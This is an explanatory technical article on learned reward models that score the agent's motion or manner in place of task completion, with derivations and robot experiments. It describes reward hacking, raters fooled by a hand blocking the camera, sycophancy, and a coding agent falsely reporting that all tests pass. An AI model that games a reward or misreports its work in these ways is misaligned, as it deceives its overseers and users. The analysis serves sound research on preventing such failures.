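# Learned rewards that track the agent's own body or state instead of the task object

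## What a learned reward is, and how it can follow the agent instead of the task

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a chatbot) acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions or words, to raise that number. In Pong, the game supplies the number, but nobody has a formula that takes in camera pixels and returns "the table is clean", or one that takes in a paragraph and returns "this answers the question". Engineers therefore often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score behaviour, and use its scores to train or select the agent's behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a division of labour in which the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it.

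The division holds only if the reward model has learned the "what". Its input is a recording of an agent at work, and in a video of a robot opening a drawer, the robot takes up much more of the picture than the drawer. The score can therefore depend mostly on how the arm moves, and training then rewards the robot for reaching convincingly towards a drawer that stays shut. A chatbot can similarly be rewarded for a long, confident answer that is wrong. How this happens depends on where the score came from.

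### Where the score comes from

One source is human choice. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Two behaviours with such a label make a *preference pair*. To turn pairs into scores they used the *Bradley–Terry model*, the rule that the chance of preferring one behaviour to another is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

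$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) is the sum of the reward model's outputs over clip A. If the two clips have equal sums, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's sum is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three points higher, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

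The formula uses only the difference in reward between the two clips, so whatever they have in common cancels, and the label carries no information about it. The rater also labels the clip as a whole, without marking which part of the picture the label is based on.

Demonstrations can replace the rater. In adversarial imitation, which Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied on simulated robot arms, a classifier D takes an image s and estimates the probability that it comes from a human expert's recording and not from the agent's own attempt. Training the classifier maximises

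$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{expert}}[\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{agent}}[\log(1 - D(s))]$$

and the agent's reward is −log(1 − D(s)). An image that the classifier cannot place earns 0.69; one that it rates 90% likely to be the expert's earns 2.3. So the label answers "whose recording is this?", and the method uses that as a stand-in for "how well is it going?". The stand-in wears out with success. Once the agent lifts blocks much as the expert does, whatever still separates the two sets of images has to come from somewhere else. Żołna and colleagues gave the expert's gripper a different colour from the agent's, and a standard version of the method got worse at lifting blocks, which it did well when the colours matched.

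The newest approach uses a vision-language model, a network trained on huge collections of images and text, to grade video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 robot episodes, each with an instruction and a grade from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). Most of the footage came from archives of demonstrations, and every demonstration got a 5. To get lower grades, they either paired a successful video with an instruction it did not satisfy or kept the instruction and cut the video short. They also added graded attempts, including failures, from RoboArena, a project in which people evaluate robot policies on real hardware. Other methods output different quantities. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort 114 methods by what their outputs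 mean, such as the probability of success, the percentage of the task completed, a preference or the return still to come.

The use of the score is much the same in each case. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write the training of a robot policy as

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\phi}\big[R_\theta(o; c)\big]$$

where c is the instruction, o is the video that results when policy π with parameters φ runs, and R is the reward model. A cheaper option leaves the policy alone, samples several candidate actions and executes the one with the best predicted score. Training usually also includes a penalty for straying from the starting policy π₀. In the idealised form on which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, build their analysis, the best policy under such a penalty reweights the starting behaviour by the exponential of the reward:

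$$\pi_\beta(o) \propto \pi_0(o)\, e^{\beta R(o)}$$

The number β is the *optimisation strength*, which is how hard training pushes the policy towards high reward and away from its starting point. At β = 0, training leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, if one behaviour scores one point above another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^β. The drawer doesn't appear in these expressions, so if the score barely depends on the drawer, the policy will barely depend on it either.

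### The drawer test

Attempts to follow the instruction "open the drawer" fall into four kinds, depending on whether the arm makes the opening motion (reaching to the handle and pulling back) and whether the drawer opens. The motion is an *agent feature*, a property of the agent or of how it acts, like speed, pose or gripper colour. The drawer's position is the *task state*, the facts that determine whether the task is done.

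| | Drawer opens | Drawer stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm makes the opening motion** | Success. Demonstrations supply plenty. | The gripper slips off the handle and the arm pulls back empty. Ordinary data hold very little of this. |
| **Arm does not make it** | The drawer opens some other way, say because the forearm snags it. Ordinary data hold almost none of this. | The arm idles, or has not got there yet. Early cuts of successful videos supply plenty. |

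A learned reward is *agent-tracking* if it changes with agent features while the task state stays the same. In the table, this appears as a difference between attempts in the same column. An empty pull and an idle arm both leave the drawer shut, so any difference between their scores comes from the arm. Comparing attempts along a row shows how much the reward depends on the drawer. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 for a success, 0.9 for an empty pull and 0 for an idle arm. That order is sensible, so the model would pass any test that checked only the ranking. But it gives the empty pull 90% of the reward for a success, even though the drawer stays shut.

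The clean way to measure such a gap is with a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ in only one feature. Locking the drawer and replaying the same arm movement would come close to producing one. The comparison should use finished attempts, because a reward for partial progress may rightly increase as the hand approaches the handle. It also needs a camera that shows the drawer. If the drawer is out of sight, the arm's movement is real evidence about what happened, and a sensible estimator would use it. Some gaps are harmless. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) points out that certain additions to a reward, known as potential shaping, change the reward at every step without changing the best policy.

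According to Tian and colleagues, the data cluster on one diagonal of the table because robot failures are slow to collect and sometimes break things, and because researchers who train policies by imitation discard them. Public archives therefore consist mainly of successes. The usual ways of creating artificial failures don't help much. Cutting a video short removes some of both the motion and the opening, while swapping the instruction pairs a complete, successful action with the wrong sentence. Liang and colleagues add that many reward models are trained on labels based on elapsed time (halfway through a demonstration counts as half done), so motion without its effect gets no label of its own. Recorded failures like RoboArena's do include some empty pulls. Without them, every remaining comparison differs in both the motion and what happens to the drawer, so no number of comparisons can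 show which of the two determined the label.

A *motion-only failure* is an attempt that moves like a successful one but does not produce the required effect. Liang and colleagues built a set of these failures with real robots, which wipe with an empty gripper or press a switch that does not flip. They require a reward model to score attempts that achieve the effect higher than these failures. None of their four test sets covers the opposite case, such as a drawer that opens without the usual motion.

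A model's scores can seem to follow the robot's arm instead of the task when something else may explain them. Lee and colleagues show two clips of a robot told to pull a drawer out, graded by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a clip in which the robot never gets hold of the handle and the drawer stays closed, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opens. When they asked the model to describe the clips, its description of the first included a grasp and a pull that had not happened, and its description of the second stopped with the gripper "appearing ready to grasp". The grades did not follow the drawer, but it is unclear whether they followed the arm. The timestamps in the descriptions run to seven seconds for the closed drawer and three for the open one, so a score that simply rose with the length of the video would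 also have been higher for the closed drawer. A high score for a *wrong-object failure*, in which the robot does the instructed action to an object the instruction did not name, is ambiguous for a different reason, because an object did move.

### Coinciding cues and biased labels

A reward model can learn to track the agent instead of the task even when every label in its training data is correct. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the features x that determine the true reward r(x) from *spurious features* z, which have no effect on the true reward but are correlated with x in the data. The reward model learns a function of both. Michaud and colleagues borrow an example from driving, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A reward learned from watching the driver may come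 to reward braking when the light is on, instead of braking when there is something to brake for. A held-out test drawn from the same source will not expose the error, because the light and the reasons for braking coincide there too.

The labels can also be biased. People may favor an attempt because of how it looks, so their choices follow something like r(x) + b(z), where b(z) is the bonus for the agent feature. For this reason, Tien and colleagues keep bias and noise in the labels separate from nuisance features. A reward model that fits biased labels perfectly also reproduces the bonus, and it scores well on held-out labels from the same raters because those labels contain the bonus too.

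The best-known early case came from biased labels. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of its work with DeepMind on preference pairs, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping ...". The raters saw the camera's view and approved. In terms of the drawer table, the data contained the motion-only failure, but it was labeled a success. OpenAI's fix is consistent with this reading, since it added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. The post shows that this failure can happen, but it includes only one animation and no count of how often the trick appeared.

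The difference matters in practice because a standard remedy for coinciding cues, collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes, can make biased labels worse. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the results were sometimes bizarre. One Pong agent avoided losing points but did not try to score, which produced extremely long rallies. Fresh comparisons help with this because a rater sees the policy's odd new behaviour and can mark it down. But if the rater is looking through the same misleading camera, each new round adds approval for the hand in front of the lens.

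Raters can also give biased labels without being fooled. The raters in the grasping example wanted a grasp and would have changed their verdict with a better view. But a rater who likes smooth movement or a confident tone may knowingly mark up a failed attempt, and better cameras will not correct that bias.

### When the manner is part of the task

Some tasks are about the agent's body, and a reward that ignored posture would be faulty for them. Besides the backflip, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner to move forward on one leg. For another simulated robot, the Ant, they asked raters to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and it learned better from the resulting reward than from comparisons generated from the benchmark's own reward function.

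How the robot moves also matters when a task calls for safety or care. Tian and colleagues told a two-armed robot to lift a lid and put it on the table without colliding with a bowl. The lid approached the table as it should, but it knocked into the bowl on the way. All three reward models they tested gave high scores. The models gave too little weight to how the robot carried out the task, so removing all information about its movement from the input would have made the problem worse.

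Whether something counts as an agent feature or as task state therefore depends on the instruction. If the user asks for a gentle grip, a certain gait or an answer in two sentences, then grip, gait and length help determine whether the task is done. Implied requirements count too, and people may disagree about what they are. For example, people who ask a robot to open a drawer rarely add that it should not pull the drawer off its rails. The drawer test makes sense only after someone has decided what the task includes.

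### Two neighbouring faults

A robot that reaches for closed drawers might have been trained with a good reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces this to features that predict the reward in training but stop predicting it elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when all the feedback was correct. In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner shows it the way. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them.

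The cause is similar to that of coinciding cues, except that the policy, rather than the reward model, learns the wrong feature. Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward model shows which of the two is at fault. The sphere-follower's reward was negative, so the policy was at fault. If the empty pull scores as well as a real opening, the reward is at fault. Watching the robot is not enough to tell, as Michaud and colleagues note, because poor behaviour may come from a bad reward or from bad training on a good one. Tien and colleagues ran this check on three simulated tasks, and each time the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than a policy trained on the true reward.

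Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent does well by a learned reward but badly by the true one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misgeneralisation in the same way. Agent-tracking is one flaw in a reward model that makes reward hacking possible, and it is present before any policy exploits it.

*Reward tampering* is interference with the scoring process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) includes any improper influence on the reward function, on the feedback that trains it, or on the information that reaches it, but excludes merely "gaming" a reward function. A robot that pulls at air in front of a closed drawer influences none of these improperly. The 2017 grasping robot is a borderline case, since its hand blocked the raters' view and so affected the feedback.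 But it did this by moving normally within the scene, and the raters approved of the same pose that blocked their view. Its reward can reasonably be counted as agent-tracking, though the two categories can overlap when the robot's body blocks the camera's view.

### From robots to text

For a chatbot, the agent features are aspects of how the answer is written, such as its length, tone, stated confidence and claims about the work behind it. The task state is whether the answer is correct, or whether the work was done. The comparison with robots is loose in one respect, because an arm and a drawer are separate objects, while a written answer is both the act and the product. Changing how an answer is written therefore often changes its content.

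An agent's description of its own work avoids that problem and fits almost exactly. Suppose a coding agent finishes by reporting that all tests pass. This report is separate from the actual state of the code, so the four-way table applies with "reports success" in place of the opening motion. A reward that rises with the report while the code stays broken is agent-tracking in the full sense.

Length is also a close fit, provided the answers being compared have the same substance. A longer answer deserves extra points if it contains a step the shorter one left out, but not if it only adds padding or a second paragraph that restates the first. Stated confidence needs similar care, because putting "certainly" in front of a wrong date changes only the manner, while a forecast of 90% is itself a claim that can be right or wrong. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on repairing reward models for text, includes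 several failures of this kind in its classification, among them fluent answers that are factually wrong and legal answers padded with Latin maxims that add nothing.

*Sycophancy*, agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, fits this pattern only partly. It is similar in that the score goes up while the correctness of the answer stays the same. Biased labels can also produce it, because people may rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. But agreement is a relation between the answer and the user's opinion. If the user states a different belief and the answer stays word for word the same, a sycophantic reward changes its score although nothing about the agent has changed. The robot case has no close counterpart to this.

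## Theory: why training data may not separate the agent from the object

A model with only two features is small enough to solve by hand, so it is the easiest way to see what a reward model learns when the arm's motion and the drawer's opening always coincide.

### One equation, two weights

Suppose a reward model receives two numbers for each attempt. The arm signal a measures how closely the arm's movement resembles the opening motion, and the object signal o measures whether the drawer has opened. The reward is a weighted sum,

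$$r = w_a\,a + w_o\,o$$

and training sets the two weights. A success has an arm signal of 3 and an object signal of 1 (the arm takes up more of the picture). An idle attempt has 0 and 0. Every preference pair in the data consists of one success and one idle attempt, so under the Bradley–Terry model

$$P(\text{success} \succ \text{idle}) = \sigma(3w_a + w_o)$$

where σ is the logistic function. If raters choose the success about 98% of the time, the best fit makes 3w_a + w_o equal to 4. The data contain no other information about the weights. Weights of 0 and 4 fit perfectly, and so do 4/3 and 0, or even 2 and −2, under which an open drawer counts against the robot. More pairs of the same kind improve the estimate of the sum, but they never reveal how to split it.

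Something other than the data must therefore determine the split. Suppose training finds the smallest weights that fit, meaning those with the lowest w_a² + w_o². The closest point to the origin on the line 3w_a + w_o = 4 is w_a = 1.2, w_o = 0.4. Gradient descent starting from zero gives the same 3:1 ratio in this model, because every update is a multiple of (3, 1), the difference between the two attempts. With these weights, the arm contributes 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 of the 4 points and the drawer contributes 0.4.

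A motion-only failure has signals of 3 and 0, so it earns 3.6. The fitted model predicts that a rater would prefer a success to idling with probability 0.98, but to a motion-only failure with probability only 0.60. No rater expressed that near-indifference. It comes entirely from choosing the smallest weights, and it depends on the size of the signals. If both signals were 1, the weights would be 2 and 2, and the failure would earn half the reward of a success instead of 90%. The example shows what can happen, but the 90% is not an estimate for a real network.

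*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the general condition for separating the effects of features in text. This condition, called latent positivity, requires every combination of the underlying features to have some chance of appearing in the data. If two features are perfectly correlated, no method can separate their effects using the data alone.

### From scores to behaviour

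To see what a policy does with such a reward, suppose training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is the penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the behaviour of π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The solution is the exponential reweighting introduced earlier, written here with its normalising constant Z:

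$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

where y is a behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this in a few lines. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives r = (1/β)[log(π_β/π₀) + log Z]. Putting this expression for r into the objective turns it into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

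Nothing in the first term depends on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π_β.

For example, a starting policy might succeed 10% of the time, produce a motion-only failure 20% of the time and idle the other 70%. The table shows the resulting policy at β = 1 under four rewards that fit the training pairs equally well.

| Arm and object weights | Reward for success, motion-only failure, idling | Share of each at β = 1 |
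|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 86%, 3%, 11% |
| 1.2 and 0.4 | 4, 3.6, 0 | 40%, 54%, 5% |
| 4/3 and 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 32%, 64%, 4% |
| 2 and −2 | 4, 6, 0 | 6%, 93%, 1% |

With the smallest weights, success quadruples, but the motion-only failure nearly triples and becomes the most common outcome. Both increase as idling becomes less common. Anyone who tracks only the success rate would see excellent progress and miss the rise in failures. Luo and colleagues later observed the same joint rise on robots, with wrong-object failures in place of motion-only ones.

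Raising β helps in this case. The ratio of successes to motion-only failures is 0.5 × e^(0.4β), so successes overtake these failures at a β of about 1.7 and reach 79% at β = 5. But the failures, at 21%, are then slightly more common than they were at the start. In the third row of the table, the ratio stays at one to two for any β because the two outcomes score the same. In the fourth row, raising β eliminates success.

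The formula is an idealisation because it assumes that training finds the exact optimum and can change the probability of each behaviour independently, whereas a real network's behaviours share parameters. It also only reweights behaviours that the starting policy already produces. If that policy never makes an empty pull, the formula keeps the probability of one at zero, but real training can produce one. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a first-order description when they fine-tune a whole policy.

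Sampling several attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one does not require this idealisation. With four attempts from the same starting policy and the smallest-weight reward, the selected attempt is a success 34% of the time, a motion-only failure 42% and idle 24%. With sixteen attempts, the success rate rises to 81%. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so the 0.4-point margin between success and motion-only failure works as well as a 4-point margin would. Training with a penalty also depends on the size of the margin.

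### When a behaviour grows

Shapira and colleagues turn the reweighting formula into a test for whether training makes a given behaviour more common. Their subject is sycophancy in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (the RLHF of their title), but the algebra applies to any behaviour. Let g be 1 when an attempt shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not. Their Theorem 1 gives the change in its frequency as

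$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if the behaviour tends to occur in the starting policy's attempts with high e^(βr). The result follows from subtracting the old frequency from the frequency after training. The frequency after training is the average of g·e^(βr) divided by Z, and Z is the average of e^(βr), so the difference is the covariance divided by Z.

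For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is the behaviour's starting frequency, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over attempts that show it, and m₀ is the same average over the rest. For the motion-only failure at β = 1 this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (36.6 − 7.7) / 13.5, or 34 percentage points, which is the rise from 20% to 54%. The comparison is with everything else the policy does. A success outscores the failure, but successes are only an eighth of "everything else", and the rest is idling.

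Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation. If the covariance between g and the reward itself, averaged over the prompts or tasks, is positive, then the behaviour becomes more common at every β up to some positive β₀. For a present-or-absent behaviour on a single task, the condition is that attempts showing it have a higher mean reward than attempts that don't. In the drawer example the means are 3.6 and 0.5. This condition is practical to check before any training, because it requires only a batch of scored attempts from the starting policy.

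The guarantee holds only up to β₀, and Shapira and colleagues show with a small example why it can't extend further. Suppose attempts with the behaviour always score 1, while the others usually score 0 but score 10 once in a hundred times. The means are 1 and 0.1, so weak optimisation makes the behaviour more common. But e^(βr) magnifies the rare 10s, and by β = 0.4 they make the behaviour less common than it was before optimisation. The reverse case is more worrying for safety, because a failure with a low average score can still become dominant under strong optimisation if a few versions of it score extremely well, and a modest sample may not contain any of them.

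### How raters' bias enters the reward

So far the raters have made no systematic mistakes, and the trouble has come from features that coincide. Shapira and colleagues trace the other route, from biased labels to a biased reward. They consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct it. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, gives no direct information about how agreement scores against correction. They therefore summarise the raters' bias using only mixed pairs,

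$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing} \succ \text{correcting})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing} \succ \text{correcting})}\right]$$

which is the average log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing answer. Their Theorem 4 says that if raters' choices really follow a Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, the learned reward gives agreeing answers a higher mean score exactly when B is positive. The proof shows that the gap in mean reward is equal to B. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds of a choice are the difference in reward, so averaging one averages the other.

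We can now calculate how much bias matters. Suppose corrections are better by 1 point on average, but raters give agreement a bonus of 0.6. Then B is −0.4, and weak optimisation still reduces agreement, though by less than with unbiased raters. If the bonus is 1.5, B is 0.5 and agreement grows. The derivation isn't specific to agreement, so the same calculation would apply to people rating a robot who give a bonus for a smooth reach.

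Shapira and colleagues prove that a simpler measure than B, the share of mixed pairs that the agreeing answer wins, can give the wrong sign. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but B is about −0.09 because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. By Theorem 2, weak optimisation therefore makes agreement less common. In this example, the effect lasts only up to a β of about 0.1. Beyond that, the policy can drop the answers that almost always lose and keep the ones that narrowly win, so agreement becomes more common.

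Real choices don't follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Theorem 5 allows for this by requiring B to exceed a margin of ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the model's average error in predicting mixed-pair choices, and all the choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the average error is two percentage points and all the probabilities are between 10% and 90%, the margin is 0.22, roughly the log-odds of a 55.5% win rate. The theorem fails without a margin of this kind. In a constructed counterexample with four answers, B is 0.32, but the fitted reward gives agreement a mean score 0.07 lower than correction.

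The theorems do not show whether real raters have this bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception. They also found that rewards were higher for agreement on a substantial minority of the prompts they tested.

### What comparisons can identify

There are also more optimistic results on how much of a reward comparisons would reveal under ideal conditions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) assumes unlimited comparisons and raters whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. If raters compare every possible fragment of behaviour with every other, the choice probabilities determine the reward completely, except for its value for events that cannot happen. If they compare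 only whole episodes, the reward can still vary, but only through harmless potential shaping and in its values for events the agent can never reach.

This result depends on the raters making errors. If they err more often when two attempts are close in quality, their choices reveal how much better one attempt is, whereas the choices of a rater who never erred would reveal only which is better. For the optimal-policy case, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the choice probabilities determine the difference in total reward between any two episodes, and that those differences determine the best policy.

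This does not contradict the drawer example. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines identifiability in terms of a dataset that is both infinite and exhaustive. The drawer data could be infinite without being exhaustive, because it has no comparisons that include an empty pull, in which the robot pulls the handle without opening the drawer, even though such a pull is possible. The exception for impossible events also matters. In a laboratory where the drawers never stick and the gripper never slips, an empty pull cannot happen. Even exhaustive comparisons there would leave the reward for an empty pull unconstrained, and the robot may later be used in a kitchen where drawers do stick.

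Lang and colleagues examine what happens when raters see only part of the situation, as when the simulated hand hid the object from the camera. Standard reward learning then captures how good an episode looks, given what the rater believes about the unseen part. They prove that if the resulting policy is not truly optimal, it must make raters overestimate its results more than a truly optimal policy would, accept worse actual results to make a better impression, or both. Knowing exactly how raters form their beliefs sometimes makes the true reward identifiable again, but in other cases the feedback is still ambiguous enough to permit an arbitrarily bad policy.

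*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward a policy gives up compared with the best available policy. In the drawer example, suppose the true reward is 4 for an open drawer and 0 otherwise, and 1% of the test attempts are motion-only failures. The smallest-weight reward is exactly right on the other 99%, so its average error is only 0.036 points. Yet a policy trained on it at β = 1 makes empty pulls more than half the time. This can happen because the average error is measured on the test attempts, and training changes which attempts occur. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) proves a related limit on tests of rewards that someone has already tried to repair.

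### What a few contrast pairs would settle

In the two-feature model, adding one new kind of pair is enough to separate the arm from the drawer. A success and a motion-only failure differ by (0, 1), so raters' choices between them determine w_o, and the old pairs then determine w_a. If raters choose the success 98% of the time here too, w_o is 4 and w_a is 0. Comparing a motion-only failure with idling would also work. If raters are indifferent between the two, w_a must be 0.

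A few labels can be enough to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose raters compare a success with a motion-only failure in ten pairs and choose the success every time. This result has a probability of 83% under a reward based only on the drawer and 0.6% under the smallest-weight reward, a ratio of about 140 to 1. That would be enough to reject the arm-heavy reward, but not to measure the weights accurately.

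Getting a reward model to learn from those ten pairs when they are mixed with thousands of others is harder. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives a bound on the error of a fitted Bradley–Terry reward that is inversely proportional to what the paper calls connectivity. For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the data vary in the direction in which they vary least. In the drawer data, leaving aside normalisation, that eigenvalue is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee. If 1% of the pairs are contrast pairs, it rises to 0.009, and if 10% are, to 0.09. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, the 1% dataset needs about a hundred times as many comparisons as the 10% dataset for the same guarantee. The bound describes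 the worst case. In the paper's simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of partial overlap on real text. They took answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then trained reward models on sets in which the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0 to 0.9; in the full dataset it is 0.63. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs with the same correlation, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs with a negative correlation. They stress that this is a statistical problem and not a failure of identifiability, since even at 0.9 some answers separate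 the two features, and unlimited data would in principle solve it.

The kind of extra information matters as well as the amount. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate both a mean and a spread for each answer. Pairwise choices cannot identify both, but adding labels that place single answers relative to two fixed thresholds can. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choosing the best of three options reveals correlations between preferences that pairwise choices cannot. Neither addition would help with the drawer if the videos stayed the same. For example, grading a success at 4 out of 4 would only repeat the equation 3w_a + w_o = 4.

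Prior assumptions can replace some missing data, and the two-feature model contains one. Because its reward is a sum, it assumes that an open drawer adds the same amount whether or not the arm makes the usual motion. Without that assumption, each of the four cells of the drawer table needs its own score, and comparisons have to link all four. Pairs of successes and idle attempts link two cells, and adding motion-only failures links a third. The fourth cell, where a forearm snags the drawer and opens it, remains unlinked, so its score could be anything.

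A stronger assumption would determine the weights without any new labels. If the designer requires the reward to depend only on the drawer's final position, then w_a is 0 and w_o is 4. However, such a reward would miss collisions like the one between the lid and the bowl. Pretraining may supply a weaker assumption, because a vision-language model that already associates the words "open the drawer" with open drawers does not start from zero weights. Experiments would be needed to measure how much this helps.

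Assumptions built into the architecture seem to help only when the training data include some examples that break the unwanted association. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models for two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They varied how often each group rated the other group's type of prompt. When there was no such overlap, all three architectures, including one built to remove the unwanted association, scored below 55% on the combinations missing from the data. With some overlap, the specialised designs did clearly better than the plain one.

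Contrast pairs are also harder to make for real videos than for a model with two known features. Nobody has a complete list of what a network could extract from a video, and each additional feature that varies with the others needs its own contrast. Staged failures can introduce new coincidences, for example if someone films all of them on one afternoon in different light. Pukdee and colleagues caution that a Bradley–Terry model may fit pairs badly when one item is an edited version of the other. The model is guaranteed to fit if the winning and losing items are drawn independently for a given prompt, and editing breaks that independence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar nevertheless recommend controlled changes to individual features over passive data collection.

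## Controlled experiments with simulated robots

In a simulator, the true reward is a known formula. Experimenters can use it to label every preference pair without a rater's bias and to measure any policy's performance exactly. If a learned reward still goes wrong, the cause must be the recordings, the model's inputs or how it was trained.

### Accurate rewards, bad policies

Tien and colleagues made the first systematic study of this kind. Their main results come from three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded attempts in which random actions replaced anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions. Comparing every pair among 324 attempts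 gave 52,326 preferences. The researchers trained a small neural network on these preferences to learn a reward, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward | Learned reward's score for these two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
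| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In the last column, the failing policy gets the higher score every time, which rules out bad policy training as the explanation. The accuracies are high because the test pairs came from another 60 attempts by the same noisy expert.

More pairs from that source had mixed effects. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%. In Reacher, success rose only from 4% to 10%, and the average true reward per attempt fell from −13 to −43. Larger networks did not solve the problem either. In one comparison, the larger of two reward networks was closer to the true reward on the recorded attempts, but further from it on the attempts that policy training later produced.

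### Why the Reacher arm spins

The policy trained on the learned Reacher reward folds its arm and spins very fast. The learned reward correctly scores an arm that only folds below one that reaches the target, but it scores an arm that folds and then spins far above both. Neither folded arm reaches the target, so the difference between their scores comes from how the agent moves, which is what the drawer test is meant to detect.

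To find the cause, Tien and colleagues used gradient *saliency maps*, which show how strongly a slight change in each part of the input affects the output. They ran one of the policy's attempts through the reward network with its weights fixed and computed the derivative of the reward with respect to every input at every time step. The derivative was slightly positive for the angular velocity of the joints. A small derivative matters only if the input varies a lot, so they also mapped the range of each input over the attempt. The ranges for angular velocity were very large.

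Suppose the learned reward mistakenly adds 0.05 points per unit of speed. If speeds in the recordings differ by at most 4 units, the mistake shifts a comparison between two attempts by at most 0.2 points and rarely changes which one wins. At a speed of 100, it adds 5 points. In the actual recordings, high velocity correlated slightly with high true reward, and there were no very fast spins that could have exposed the mistake. The cues didn't have to coincide perfectly, as they did in the drawer example. A small leftover weight on velocity was enough to cause the problem because policy training could push the velocity far beyond anything in the data.

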